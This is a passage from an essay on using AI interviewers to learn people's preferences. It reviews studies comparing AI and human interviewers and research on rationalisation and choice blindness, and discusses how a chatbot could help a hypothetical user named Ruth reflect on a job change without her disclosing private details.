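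The interviews with 125 creative professionals revealed a clearer conflict, because the same people expressed both sides of it. All of them wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". This artist may have been failing to act on a considered preference, or may have discovered that control mattered less than expected. An interviewer who noticed the conflict could ask whether the artist would rather change how they use AI or how much control they aim to keep.

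The same tool then interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages for a much larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible in their lives. Many people who began by talking about productivity went on to describe something else, such as some who wanted AI to handle their email but turned out to want more time with their families. Overall, 19% mainly wanted to do better or more meaningful work, and 11% mainly wanted free time.

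The second answer is more useful to a chatbot, because someone who wants to be home by six may not want help taking on extra projects. But it isn't necessarily more honest, because "more time with my family" is a more admirable answer than "less email", and a question about deeper hopes invites an admirable reply. The participants had also chosen to use Claude and to talk to it about AI, so they can't represent people who distrust it.

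### AI and human interviewers

Several studies suggest that AI can conduct a competent interview. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2024) compared an AI interviewer with human experts. Sociology PhD students who read the transcripts rated the AI's interviews about as highly as an average expert's, according to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, quoted in Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a small study, randomly assigned students to an AI or a human interviewer on political topics and found that the two produced data of comparable quality.

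In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person, and told them which it was. The questions were about times when the students had needed help with their studies, including a time when they hadn't asked for it.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
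| Average text from the student (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average length of an answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI took about 3 seconds to ask each question, compared with 39 for a person, so it asked more questions and collected 65% more text. Answers did not differ significantly in length or specificity, but with so few students, the human interviewers could have had an advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

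All 22 skipped questions came from students in the AI group. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of its follow-up questions. If refusing is easier, that could help preference learning, because a student who feels obliged to answer a person might give a vague or false reply, while a skipped question shows where an answer is missing.

None of these comparisons tested whether the answers were true, and neither did a far larger field experiment in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). In that experiment, either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 job applicants. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The AI may have drawn out more relevant information, but applicants want to impress, so they may have been more persuasive without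 being more honest.

### Steering, fluency and rationalisation

Anyone who helps Ruth think will influence her to some extent, if only by choosing what to ask about. Li and colleagues compared how people judged the new cases after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a paragraph alone, and found no sign that the conversations had shifted people's judgements. This is reassuring about five minutes of neutral questions, but individual changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and a month of conversations could have a larger effect.

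An AI could use Lichtenstein and Slovic's discovery to check whether its questions are influencing the answers. It could ask Ruth which job she would choose and, on another day, what pay cut she would accept. If her answers implied the same ranking, the wording probably mattered little. If they conflicted, the AI should record that she was undecided and show her the conflict, because either answer alone would give a false impression of certainty.

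Interviews also favour people who express themselves easily. Ruth can explain her fear of ending up like her father, but someone with the same fear who can't put it into words will leave a less detailed record, and a system that pools many interviews may give that person less influence. Yes-or-no questions and concrete cases reduce this advantage, and they worked well in Li and colleagues' study. The moral graph also helps, because participants can vote for a value that somebody else has put into words.

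Fluency can mislead the speaker as well. In an experiment Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1993, students chose a poster to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. They tended to choose different posters from the students who hadn't written reasons, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choices. The researchers suggested that people focus on the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. For example, it is easier to explain why a poster is funny than why a painting is beautiful. An AI that presses Ruth to justify each feeling could lead her to a well-argued choice that she later regrets.

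People can explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. In a later experiment by the same group, people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

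This is a problem for a natural safeguard, letting people correct what an AI has concluded about them. Editing a values card or ChatGPT's memory summary will catch obvious errors, such as a note that a vegetarian likes steak. But if the AI wrongly tells Ruth that she values adventure over security, she may accept the description, find reasons for it and start to believe it. If the AI asked her again a month later, her answer would seem to confirm the mistake.

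The AI could reduce this risk by having Ruth write down her own answer before she sees its version. It could then show her both and ask about the differences. When it asks again later, it could reword the question and leave out the earlier answers, so that she has to think afresh instead of remembering what she said.

### Reflection without disclosure

Deeper questions also require more trust. Ruth can answer "Which job do you prefer?" briefly, but "What are you afraid of losing?" leads straight to her illness. If she doesn't trust the chatbot, she may give a respectable reason instead, and every later question will build on it. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 people said they had felt less pressure with an AI than they would have with a human researcher. But some of them evidently still didn't prefer an AI. On an ambiguously worded question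 that compared the two, 38% leaned towards a human interviewer and only 20% towards an AI.

The methods for protecting confidential answers can help, but Ruth can also reflect without telling the chatbot everything. It could list costs that people often overlook when they change jobs, including insurance, debt repayments and a few months without income. She could look up the prices and do the sums on paper. She might then tell it, "I want to keep an insured salary for the next two years." The chatbot would learn a preference that she had thought about, without learning of her debt or her illness.

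The AI would have less to check her reasoning against, and it couldn't tell her if she had misread the price of her treatment. It also wouldn't know when her circumstances had changed, but it could record when she stated the preference and how long she expected it to last, then ask her again before the two years were up.
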